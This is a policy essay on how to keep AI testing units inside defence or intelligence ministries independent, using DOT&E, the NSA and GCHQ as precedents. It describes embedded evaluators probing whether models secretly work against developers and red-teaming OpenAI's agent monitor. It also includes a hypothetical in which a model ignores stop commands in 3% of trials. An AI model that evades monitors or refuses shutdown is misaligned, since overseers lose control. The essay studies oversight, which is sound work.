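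The record is worse on land. Soldiers testing the Army's new Ajax armoured vehicle suffered from noise and vibration, and the trials continued despite early warnings. A review the ministry published in 2021 found that its purchasing system still didn't give safety the same weight as cost, schedule and military capability. In November 2025, weeks after the ministry had declared the first vehicles ready for operations, about 30 soldiers became ill on an exercise, and a minister paused the use of Ajax. The regulators inside the ministry did not prevent either episode.

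A regulator also has to work with an existing culture. Whitehead, Jun and Waterson studied RAF personnel in the 18 months after the Nimrod report and again in 2016. Early obstacles to change included fear of lawsuits, a shortage of safety expertise, a "can-do" attitude and rule-breaking that people had come to see as normal. Leadership and training helped. An AI unit in a defence ministry would meet some of the same attitudes among officers who are used to making imperfect equipment work.

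### A weapons tester with a direct line to Congress

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether weapons work when ordinary troops use them in realistic conditions. Congress created the post in 1983 after scandals that included rifles jamming in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failing its tests. The Senate voted for it by 91 to 5, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

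Congress designed the post to withstand pressure from colleagues. Under the U.S. Code, the Director and staff are independent of every official responsible for buying weapons. The Director can take an opinion straight to the defence secretary without anyone's approval, send observers to tests and see any department record the job requires. Every year the Director must report to the secretary and to Congress at the same time, so the secretary can't edit the report first. If the report is classified, Congress must also get an unclassified version.

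The President can dismiss the Director but must tell both Houses of Congress why. This requirement is weaker than protection from dismissal, but it is probably more likely to survive *Trump v. Slaughter* because it doesn't limit the President's power to dismiss the Director.

The Director doesn't have a veto. *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, a section of the U.S. Code, prevents a major weapon from going beyond a small first production run until its initial operational testing is complete. The Director reports on the results, but the law doesn't require them to be good, and the secretary's officials can buy the weapon anyway.

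The V-22 Osprey shows how this works when the buyers are impatient. The Marine Corps wanted the aircraft, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, to replace its old helicopters. In April 2000 an Osprey crashed during a test mission, killing 19 marines. In November the Director, Philip Coyle, reported that the Osprey was "operationally effective, but not operationally suitable", meaning that it could do the job but units couldn't yet keep it working well enough. DOT&E also wanted more tests of vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own disturbed air and loses lift.

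The Marine Corps didn't accept that the finding should delay the Osprey. On 30 November 2000, its officers listed 118 improvements and cited the Navy's own tester, who had called the aircraft suitable three weeks earlier (U.S. Marine Corps, *MV-22 ready for Full-Rate Production*, 2000). The same day, the Pentagon's spokesman told reporters that the Osprey was ready for production according to Coyle's report (Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing*, 2000). Journalists could challenge him because Coyle's less favourable verdict was public.

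Another Osprey crashed on 11 December and killed four marines. Early in 2001 GAO, Congress's auditor, also found that the aircraft wasn't ready. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* credits GAO's work with persuading the department to postpone full production, although two fatal crashes in a year must also have influenced the decision. The department didn't authorise full production until September 2005. DOT&E's *V-22 Osprey Joint Advanced Vertical Lift Aircraft* says the office reported that month that the aircraft was suitable.

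The internal tester didn't stop the programme alone, but it put the problem on record while the buyers were saying they had fixed it, which gave others a finding to use. Coyle and the Navy's tester reached different verdicts with evidence from the same aircraft, and the Navy's tester, who belonged to the service buying it, was more easily satisfied. That fits the worry about ministries testing models they have bought, though the Navy's tester may have given the 118 improvements more credit in good faith.

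### How to weaken a tester without changing the law

DOT&E does well on most of the seven tests, including those for a statute, separation from buyers, a right of access and a right to report. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, reduced its capacity to use those rights. In his memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he objected to "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that he said slowed the delivery of weapons.

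The order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 had been filled. The office also had to end its contractors' support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By January 2026 the number of posts had risen to 45. The cyber team had nine of its ten posts back, but the land warfare team had gone from 19 to five, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

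The office's oversight list fell from 265 weapons programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 in the previous four years. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. Even with the shorter list, the office had 3.8 programmes for every authorised civilian post in January 2026 (173 ÷ 45), up from 2.1 before the cuts (265 ÷ 126).

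Remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to watch, including some in fields they didn't know. When the contractors' work ended abruptly, staff lost access to test data for about two months because a contractor had managed the database. The Director's legal right to see all records was of little use during that time. Staff also lost some of the secure rooms where they read classified files.

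The office also lost its deputy directors from the Senior Executive Service, who had roughly the standing of two-star generals, and gave their duties to less senior staff. A general running a weapons programme can more easily ignore a junior official who asks for another month of tests.

Hegseth's case for the cuts has some merit. Troops who wait years for better equipment face danger too, and he said in November 2025 that the department meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The armed services also have their own testers, and GAO agreed that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. Much of the evidence of damage comes from the office's own staff, who have an interest in keeping it large. GAO didn't identify any weapon that reached troops with a fault testers had missed because of the cuts, though such a fault could take years to appear.

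The greater worry is that programmes can avoid DOT&E altogether. Some now use a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition, which skips several of the usual steps. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on this route, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in the 2024 fiscal year to oversee more of them. The law names major programmes but doesn't mention the faster route. AI purchases could escape oversight in a similar way, since the department wants new models within weeks and often buys them as services.

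Congress responded to the cuts in its defence act for the 2026 fiscal year, which requires the secretary to request enough money for the Director's statutory duties, according to Warren's office. Another instruction gave DOT&E 60 days to explain how the reorganisation had affected its work, but by May 2026 it had missed that deadline. Even before the cuts, the law said that the Director "shall have sufficient professional staff". Such a requirement is hard to enforce when the secretary decides how much is enough.

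### Twenty-five years of reports disappear

On 30 July 2026 the current Director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of the office's annual reports, none of which was classified. The department's reason was that enemies could use AI to combine harmless facts from many reports into a detailed picture of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg article. Readers now need a military identity card, which requires an FBI background check.

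The department's fear is plausible, because AI makes it easy to search thousands of pages for a pattern. But it is a better reason to be careful in future reports than to hide old ones that foreign governments have had up to 25 years to copy. The restriction was also incomplete, and it inconvenienced ordinary readers most. Responsible Statecraft found that many reports still opened for anyone with the direct link, and the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put copies in its online archive.

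Greg Williams of the same group argued that a 2011 law requires the department to post such reports online. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore them. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that Congress has used the reports when deciding which weapons to fund. Legislators with access can still read them, but experts outside government can no longer easily alert those legislators to anything they have missed.

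At her 2025 confirmation hearing, Henninger had promised to inform the public about weapons' problems "to the maximum extent possible", which left her to decide what was possible. The publication halts at CAISI, in a civilian department, and DOT&E, in a military one, happened within about two months of each other. Congress had required DOT&E by law to publish. That duty didn't prevent the restriction, but it let critics allege a specific breach, which CAISI's critics couldn't do.

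### The NSA and a suspicious random number

The NSA breaks foreign codes and helps protect American communications. The government put these jobs together because both need the same mathematicians. The two jobs conflict when the agency finds a weakness in a product that Americans and foreigners both use.

The best-known example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a formula for generating random numbers. Encryption needs numbers that an enemy can't guess, and computers produce them by applying such a formula to a secret starting value. The NSA wrote and promoted Dual_EC_DRBG, and in 2006 NIST, the civilian standards agency, included it in a federal standard.

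The formula works with two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object on which a computer can "multiply" a point by a number easily but can't practically reverse the process. Call the generator's secret state *s*. In simplified form, each step does two things:

- It multiplies Q by *s* and outputs most of the digits of the resulting point's first coordinate.
- It multiplies P by *s* and keeps the first coordinate of that point as the next secret state.

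Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *e* such that P = *e*Q. An eavesdropper who also knows *e* can take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for its 16 missing bits, and find a small set of candidates for the point *s*Q. Multiplying the right candidate by *e* gives *e*(*s*Q) = *s*(*e*Q) = *s*P, which reveals the next state. The eavesdropper can then predict every number the generator will produce, and so read the messages it protects. Nobody knows a practical way to do this without *e*.

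Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007. They didn't claim that anyone had the secret number, and nobody has publicly proved that the NSA has it. But the standard didn't explain where P and Q came from. In September 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden described the agency's efforts to weaken the standard. NIST told people that month to stop using the formula, and later withdrew it.

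By then it was in commercial products. In 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed that intruders had tampered with its firewall software. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced the software's Q with their own, which let them exploit the same mathematical weakness that one government may have wanted for itself.

NIST's status as a civilian agency didn't prevent any of this. The law required NIST to consult the NSA, and NIST relied on the NSA's expertise. In 2014, outside reviewers told NIST to build up enough expertise of its own to reach independent judgements. An AI centre that borrows the NSA's specialists needs staff who can judge their advice, and it needs to publish the reasoning behind a test wherever it can. Shumow and Ferguson could find the weakness because the formula was public, whereas the benchmark for AI models is classified.

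### Keep the flaw or report it?

When an American agency finds an unknown flaw in software, it can tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw for spying. The government decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. A board with members from the intelligence agencies, the defence department and civilian departments such as Commerce and the Treasury weighs the danger to users against the value to spies. The board votes if its members can't agree, and a department that loses can appeal to more senior officials. The NSA, which has the strongest interest in keeping flaws, runs the secretariat that handles the board's paperwork.

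The process gives both sides of the argument a part in the decision, which the June order doesn't do for judgements about models. But agencies don't have to submit a flaw if an agreement with a contractor or foreign partner restricts what they can do with it.

The NSA had kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for about five years when it learned that someone had stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw. It warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May other attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers for ransom. WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of the 236 hospital and health trusts in England. Many victims hadn't installed the fix, so the NSA wasn't solely responsible, but they would have had years instead of weeks to install it if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found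 it.

The NSA has handled other flaws better. In January 2020 it publicly reported a serious flaw in how Windows 10 checked digital signatures, one that would have been valuable to spies. The government also told Congress that it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but it didn't say publicly how many it had kept secret, so outsiders can't work out what proportion it disclosed.

A model that finds hundreds of software flaws would severely strain this process, because the board's members discuss each case individually. Testing one new model could give them more cases in a week than they used to see in a year.

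### A public service inside GCHQ

Britain took the dual role further by building its public cyber security body, the National Cyber Security Centre, inside GCHQ. The centre, which opened in October 2016, publishes advice and helps victims of attacks, and it can draw on secret intelligence for both. GCHQ, like the NSA, also wants to break into foreign systems.

In 2018, GCHQ published its own process for handling security flaws. Its starting position is that telling the manufacturer is normally best. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) leads the senior committee that decides disputed cases, so the decision-maker's main job is cyber defence, but they still work for GCHQ's director. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the process from outside.

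The NCSC's most relevant work for AI concerned Huawei, a private Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In 2010 Huawei opened a testing centre at Banbury under an arrangement with the British government. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances and examined the company's source code. From 2014 a board led by GCHQ's cyber security chief published an annual report, and outside auditors checked whether the centre was free from Huawei's control.

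The reports became steadily harsher. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance about the equipment, and in 2019 it found serious defects in how Huawei wrote software and no credible plan to fix them. The testers couldn't confirm that the code they had examined was the code running in British networks, a problem familiar to people who test AI models.

So a security agency had examined a powerful company's product and published findings that the company disliked. The findings were also awkward for ministers, who still decided in January 2020 to let Huawei supply part of the country's 5G networks. They reversed the decision in July, after American sanctions led the NCSC to conclude that it could no longer manage the risk. The board's reports had influenced the debate, but the board had no power to ban anything.

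This case shows that a unit inside an intelligence agency can be frank in public, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Huawei badly wanted access to the British market, so it agreed to a degree of inspection that an American AI developer might refuse. GCHQ didn't depend on Huawei's equipment for its own operations. Criticising a Chinese company also pleased the United States, Britain's closest intelligence ally, which might not welcome criticism of OpenAI or Google.

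### Where the comparison with AI fails

The nuclear board, the MAA and DOT&E mostly watch equipment that the government owns or has ordered. Their right of access applies to colleagues and contractors. DOT&E can demand any record in the defence department, but a private company holds a frontier model's training data and weights, and most of the model's users have nothing to do with defence. A ministry could write access into a purchase contract, as Huawei's British customers in effect did. Access would then depend on the developer wanting the sale, and would cover the military copy of the model more easily than the public one.

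AI also changes faster than anything these bodies were set up to inspect. Nearly five years passed between DOT&E's unfavourable report on the Osprey and its favourable one. In 2026 OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra within months, and a developer can also alter a model's behaviour between releases. The MAA approves a design that engineers then change slowly and under control. A similar approval for an AI model could be out of date almost as soon as it was issued, unless testers could keep examining the model in use.

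Weapons testers have been slow to adapt even to ordinary software. In December 2025 GAO urged the department to involve testers earlier and test repeatedly during development. The department fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, but by August 2026 it hadn't addressed any of them, according to Warren's office. It would make sense to give an AI unit DOT&E's legal protections but not its timetable.

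The largest difference between older watchdogs and AI safety units may be that the older watchdogs have agreed standards. An aircraft inspector knows the temperature at which fuel ignites and the stress a wing must bear. DOT&E can compare a weapon with the written requirements of the service that ordered it. No comparable document sets how often a general-purpose model may disobey an instruction, or how much help with biology is too much. Even an overseer with every protection in the seven tests would have to make a contestable judgement, and a ministry that disliked the result could blame the method.

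AI accidents are also harder to learn from than aircraft accidents. Investigators could work out what had probably happened to the Nimrod from the crew's messages, photographs of the wreckage and the histories of other aircraft. A model's developer holds the logs needed to explain its behaviour, and an incident on a classified network might leave no evidence that outsiders can see. The older watchdogs gained much of their authority after a disaster or public scandal had discredited the people who had been checking their own work. A ministry that can keep its AI failures secret may never face similar pressure to accept independent checks.

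## Which safeguards would make a security-housed unit more independent?

A government that puts an AI testing unit inside a defence or intelligence ministry can write safeguards into the unit's rules before anything goes wrong. Each of the eight measures below would help the unit meet at least one of the seven tests. Most have a precedent in another field. A determined minister could get round any single one of them.

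### Law, leadership and money

A founding statute prevents a minister from abolishing the unit or changing its task by order. Obernolte's bill would provide a statute for the American civilian centre, and Labour once planned one for AISI. Passing a statute takes parliamentary time, and its definitions can go out of date. If the statute covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, for example, it will miss a smaller model that hacks just as well.

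A minister can avoid the statute without repealing it. The ministry can call a deployment a pilot or buy the model as part of a larger cloud contract, much as some American weapons programmes avoid DOT&E by taking a faster purchasing route. It can also set up a second testing team that it controls and listen to that one instead. The statute should therefore cover every use of a frontier model by the ministry, whatever the type of contract.

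The head of the unit has less to fear from reporting a bad result if ministers can dismiss them only for misconduct or incapacity before a fixed term ends. Britain gives the head of its National Audit Office similar protection, with a ten-year term and removal only after a vote of both Houses of Parliament. However, a ministry may have to keep a poor head until the term ends. Knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly, so five years would make more sense than ten. A minister could still leave the post empty when the term ends, or appoint an acting head who wants the permanent job. The law can limit this by having the deputy take over automatically until a new head starts.

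Protection from removal is less secure in the United States after *Trump v. Slaughter*, but it may still be possible. The Congressional Research Service explains that the majority held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties". A unit that only tests its own ministry's models takes little action against private parties. The court also left open how far Congress can protect "inferior officers", who answer to a superior below the President. The head of a unit inside the defence department would probably be an inferior officer.

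The research service suggests two other ways to limit a president's influence over a commission. Congress could require a quorum before the commission acts, or a supermajority, so that a member from the other party has to agree. Both rules make action harder, which is useful when people fear an agency's power. The greater danger with a testing unit is that it stays silent, as happened at the American nuclear safety board when it lacked a quorum. A three-member testing board could instead publish its findings on a set date unless all three members vote to withhold them.

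A protected budget stops a minister from punishing the unit by cutting its funds. In Britain a commission of MPs examines the National Audit Office's budget and puts it to the House of Commons, so the departments that the office audits don't set it. A ministry could also give the testers a fixed share of what it spends on models, though they would then gain from larger purchases. The US defence department's four agreements with frontier developers allow up to $800 million in total, so a one per cent share would raise at most $8 million, not far below what Congress gives CAISI in a year.

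Protecting the unit's budget also makes it harder to move funds in an emergency, and it doesn't protect everything testers need. A minister can leave the budget intact but still freeze hiring, end contractors' support or take away secure rooms. Staff at DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, faced cuts of this kind in 2025. The law would have to set a minimum number of staff and let the unit's head choose them.

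### Distance from the people who want the model

The unit's head could report to someone who neither buys models nor commands the people who use them, as at Britain's military aviation regulator and DOT&E. The testers would know somewhat less, because people outside a project hear about its problems later. A more serious weakness is that everyone in a ministry ultimately answers to the minister, so a separate reporting line does little if the minister wants the model, as Hegseth wanted Claude without restrictions. The unit therefore also needs to report its findings to someone outside the ministry. It could send them straight to the legislature, as DOT&E does.

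Independence can also suffer, less visibly, when staff move between testing and buying models. An officer may hesitate to fail a model if the general who wanted it could be their boss next year. A rule could bar testers from any purchasing or operational post connected with a model for two years after they test it, and bar buyers from testing models they chose. The nearest AI precedents apply to outside testers. The European Commission, for example, checks experts' past contracts with developers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cooling-off periods among its protocols for outside researchers working inside the company.

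A bar on staff moves would make the unit hard to staff, because few people can do this work and armed forces rotate their officers often. A minister could also weaken the bar by granting waivers or hiring contractors it doesn't cover. The unit could reduce these problems by relying on civilian specialists whose promotions are decided by the unit's head, and by publishing the number of waivers.

A joint determination requires a civilian body and a security body to agree before a model counts as safe enough to deploy. This separates the decision from the buyers and means a bad result can affect whether the model is deployed. Executive Order 14409 only requires the NSA Director to consult other officials. A joint decision would also require the head of CAISSI to sign.

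Requiring both the ministry and a civilian body to approve a deployment takes longer than requiring one signature, and the two may disagree. If the deployment can go ahead after 14 days of deadlock, the ministry can get its way by waiting. Blocking it until both agree would give the civilian body a veto, which few defence ministries would accept. One compromise is to send the dispute to the head of government, who must decide in writing.

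Denying security clearances is the easiest way to get round a joint decision. A civilian official who can't read the file has to sign without seeing the evidence or refuse without being able to explain why. American courts are unlikely to help, since the Supreme Court held in 1988 that a review board couldn't review the substance of the Navy's decision to deny a clearance. The law could instead guarantee that a fixed number of the civilian body's staff see every test the body has to judge.

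### Publishing findings and answering them

Hickok (2026) objects in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress. A law could require two versions of every report, with the full version going to a cleared committee, perhaps within 14 days, and a public version following, perhaps within 60. The law would list what the public version must contain, including any dissent among the testers. A minister who needed more time, perhaps because hospitals were still repairing a flaw, would have to announce the delay.

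Requiring public summaries of the unit's reports would protect its freedom to report. The summaries would take some staff time and carry a small risk that adversaries learn something by combining many of them. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) already works under a similar rule. A minister could respond with summaries too vague to be useful, or put them where ordinary readers can't open them. A numbered public list of tests would make it harder to hide a report completely, because a missing number would show that the ministry was withholding one.

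Requiring ministers to respond publicly to the unit's findings would give it some power to trigger action while leaving the decision with them. The American energy secretary must respond in this way to the nuclear safety board. Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 requires ministers to respond to an expert committee's annual progress report by a fixed date. Responding takes a few hours of a minister's time and causes some embarrassment, so governments may accept this duty more readily than giving the unit a veto.

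A minister can accept a finding in public and then do nothing, so the unit should report again after six months on what has changed. Companies could have a similar duty. In Rosen and O'Brien, Theo Bearman wants the American framework to set clear expectations for how developers act on findings before releasing a model to others.

In the United States, duties to publish and to answer are also legally safer than protecting the unit's head from dismissal. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's right to set general procedures for how agencies work. If the head is replaced, the same duties bind the successor.

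### Research centres as assessors

The ministry could also have somebody outside it check its work. The Federation of American Scientists proposed on 9 October 2026 that the defence department appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the evaluation of frontier models. Contractors run these centres for a federal agency under long agreements. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026) counts 41 of them and explains that many federal limits on pay and hiring don't apply to them. That would help them hire AI specialists, whom the government struggles to afford.

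The federation names four candidates for the outside assessor: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. It bases the proposal on FedRAMP, a federal programme in which outside assessors check cloud services before agencies approve them. It accepts that another assessor adds time and expense, but says both are manageable because the centres are already equipped for secret work.

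The paper argues that they are independent because their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers' money and "hold no stake" in how the government classifies a model. This is a good safeguard against financial pressure from developers, though not against other kinds, and most commercial evaluators lack it.

Using one of these centres wouldn't protect against pressure from the defence department. Gallo's list shows that the department sponsors all four, which together spent about $3 billion of federal research money in the 2024 fiscal year. The department's sponsor must approve all of a centre's work before it goes on contract, so a centre couldn't open an inquiry that the department didn't want. The office of Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering who negotiated with Anthropic, sets the policies for overseeing the centres. The Institute for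 Defense Analyses' centre also does much of its research for the NSA, whose benchmark it would be assessing.

Federal rules give the centres some protection by requiring them to work objectively and independently and to be free of organisational conflicts of interest. Their contracts can also run for five years and are renewable, so an unwelcome report needn't end the relationship. GAO found in 2019 that the conflict-of-interest policies of the department's five study and analysis centres met the rules, but none of the federation's four candidates is one of these. The rules also require a centre to disclose its activities fully to its sponsor, which is different from disclosing them to Congress or the public.

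A civilian customer would improve the arrangement. Congress limits how much staff time these centres can spend on defence department work, and officials have told GAO that demand far exceeds the limit. Work for other agencies doesn't count towards the limit, so the Commerce Department could commission the assessments and receive the results itself. However, the defence department would still be the centres' main customer.

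The Commerce Department could also use a centre of its own. NIST already sponsors one for cybersecurity, which MITRE runs. But MITRE's defence centre spent about 60 times as much federal research money in 2024 ($1,431.7 million against $23.6 million), so MITRE would still have a strong reason to please the defence department. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new centre for the Commerce Department that would evaluate models, among other tasks. This new centre would solve the problem of the defence sponsor better than the October plan, but it would take longer to set up.

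Under the other half of the October proposal, NIST would consult the directors of the NSA and CISA before publishing its criteria for trusted partners. The criteria would depend on an organisation's function, so a water company might qualify because its failure would harm thousands of people. Publishing the criteria would make favouritism easier to spot, with few drawbacks, unless officials wrote broad exceptions into them. It wouldn't protect the testers or their findings.

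### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators working inside AI companies could give a second opinion that doesn't depend on the ministry. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give independent evaluators access to Anthropic similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Amodei wanted the evaluators to publish their main findings "without editorial control".

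Two people familiar with the talks said that by early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knew could reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

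Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they examine. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profit groups that would use their own money.

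OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will check whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR, a non-profit evaluator, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward.
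- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it finds.

This is deep access, but less than an employee has. Apollo gets a team of six for four months, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complains in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

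Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for mishandling sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. The dismissals give their former colleagues a new reason to be cautious, whichever account is correct.

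Even so, outsiders have found things that a government test of a finished model would probably miss. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and had found several new weaknesses. The same two organisations had earlier investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, because they noticed gaps in the data and got a fuller set of transcripts only on their last visit. They stood by their findings, but said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

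An embedded evaluator relies on the developer, and a security-housed unit relies on the ministry, so each may report something that the other has a reason to play down. But they don't examine quite the same systems, since no public agreement gives embedded evaluators access to the versions of models on military networks. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to use a test to learn much about how a model behaves in other settings. A good result inside OpenAI would therefore be weak evidence of how an army's altered copy behaves.

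A government could also bring outsiders into its own process. Bearman points out that the NSA's benchmarking has no apparent role for independent evaluators. He wants standards for giving qualified evaluators access to models. His colleague Joe O'Brien suggests a reserve of experts who already have security clearances and can help in an emergency. Some of them could check a ministry's results between emergencies.

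Paying for audits remains the hardest problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, assign them to companies and pay for audits through industry fees. A company couldn't then choose a friendly auditor, but the fees would be optional, so it could stay out of the scheme.

Ministries could easily copy one of Apollo's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. A testing unit with the same right could tell the public that the ministry had cut part of a report and whether the cut affected the unit's conclusions.

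### A failed test three weeks before deployment

Suppose an army wants a model to manage supplies at its headquarters by sending orders to other software. Three weeks before the planned deployment, testers tell the model to stop in 200 trials, and it carries on in six of them, a failure rate of 3%. At that rate, if officers had to stop it 50 times a day, it would carry on once or twice a day on average. The project team replies that the clerks the model would replace make more mistakes than that, which may be true.

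What happens after the test depends on who ran it. A unit inside the ministry might run it with none of the eight measures in place, or a civilian institute might run it with cleared staff at the ministry's invitation. Under a joint decision, a law requires the heads of both bodies to sign before deployment. If either refuses, the army must wait 30 days unless the prime minister overrules the refusal in writing. Parliament's defence committee gets the full report and any decision to overrule, and a public summary follows within 60 days.

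| Question | Unit inside the ministry | Civilian institute with cleared staff | Joint decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the failure? | The unit's superiors and the project team; the minister only if someone passes it on | Also the institute's head and, if cleared, its minister | Both bodies, their ministers and the defence committee |
| Who can delay deployment? | The army or the defence minister | The army or the defence minister | Either head, for 30 days |
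| Who can overrule the testers? | The officer in charge of the project | The army, since the institute only advises | The prime minister, in writing |
| What becomes public? | Nothing, unless the minister agrees | Perhaps a test of the commercial version | A summary within 60 days |

A persuasive head of a unit inside the ministry could still convince the minister to wait. But if the unit's report goes first to the officer in charge of the project, that officer may accept the risk without telling the minister, who might learn of it only after an accident.

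The civilian institute can't delay the army either, but its minister can raise the matter in cabinet. It can also repeat the test on the commercial version of the model, which isn't secret, and warn hospitals and companies if the same fault appears there. The repeat test wouldn't reveal a fault that came from the army's own training of the model. The defence ministry could also decline to invite the institute next time.

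Under the joint decision, if either head refuses to sign, the army misses its deployment date, because the 30-day wait is longer than the time left. Both heads would therefore be under great pressure to sign. The army would also have a strong reason to ask for tests months earlier, which might be the rule's most useful effect. A determined minister could try to avoid the rule by calling the deployment a trial or declaring an emergency. The law would need an emergency exception, because soldiers may be in danger without the model, but the exception could expire after 14 days.

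Much of the advantage of the joint decision comes from its reporting rules. Parliament could impose the same rules on the unit inside the ministry: the committee would get a copy of the unit's reports, any decision to overrule the unit would have to be in writing, and a summary would be made public. The second signature adds a judge whose career doesn't depend on the defence minister.

Suppose the developer sends a repaired model with a week left. The testers have time for only 50 trials, and the model stops every time. An unrepaired model would pass that test about one time in five (0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22). Inside the ministry, the officer whose project is running late decides whether 50 trials are enough. The civilian institute can write that they are too few, but the army can still deploy the model. Under the joint decision, the civilian head can insist on another 50 trials, which would cut the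 chance of an unrepaired model passing to about one in 20. If the army won't wait, the prime minister has to sign an order for it to go ahead.
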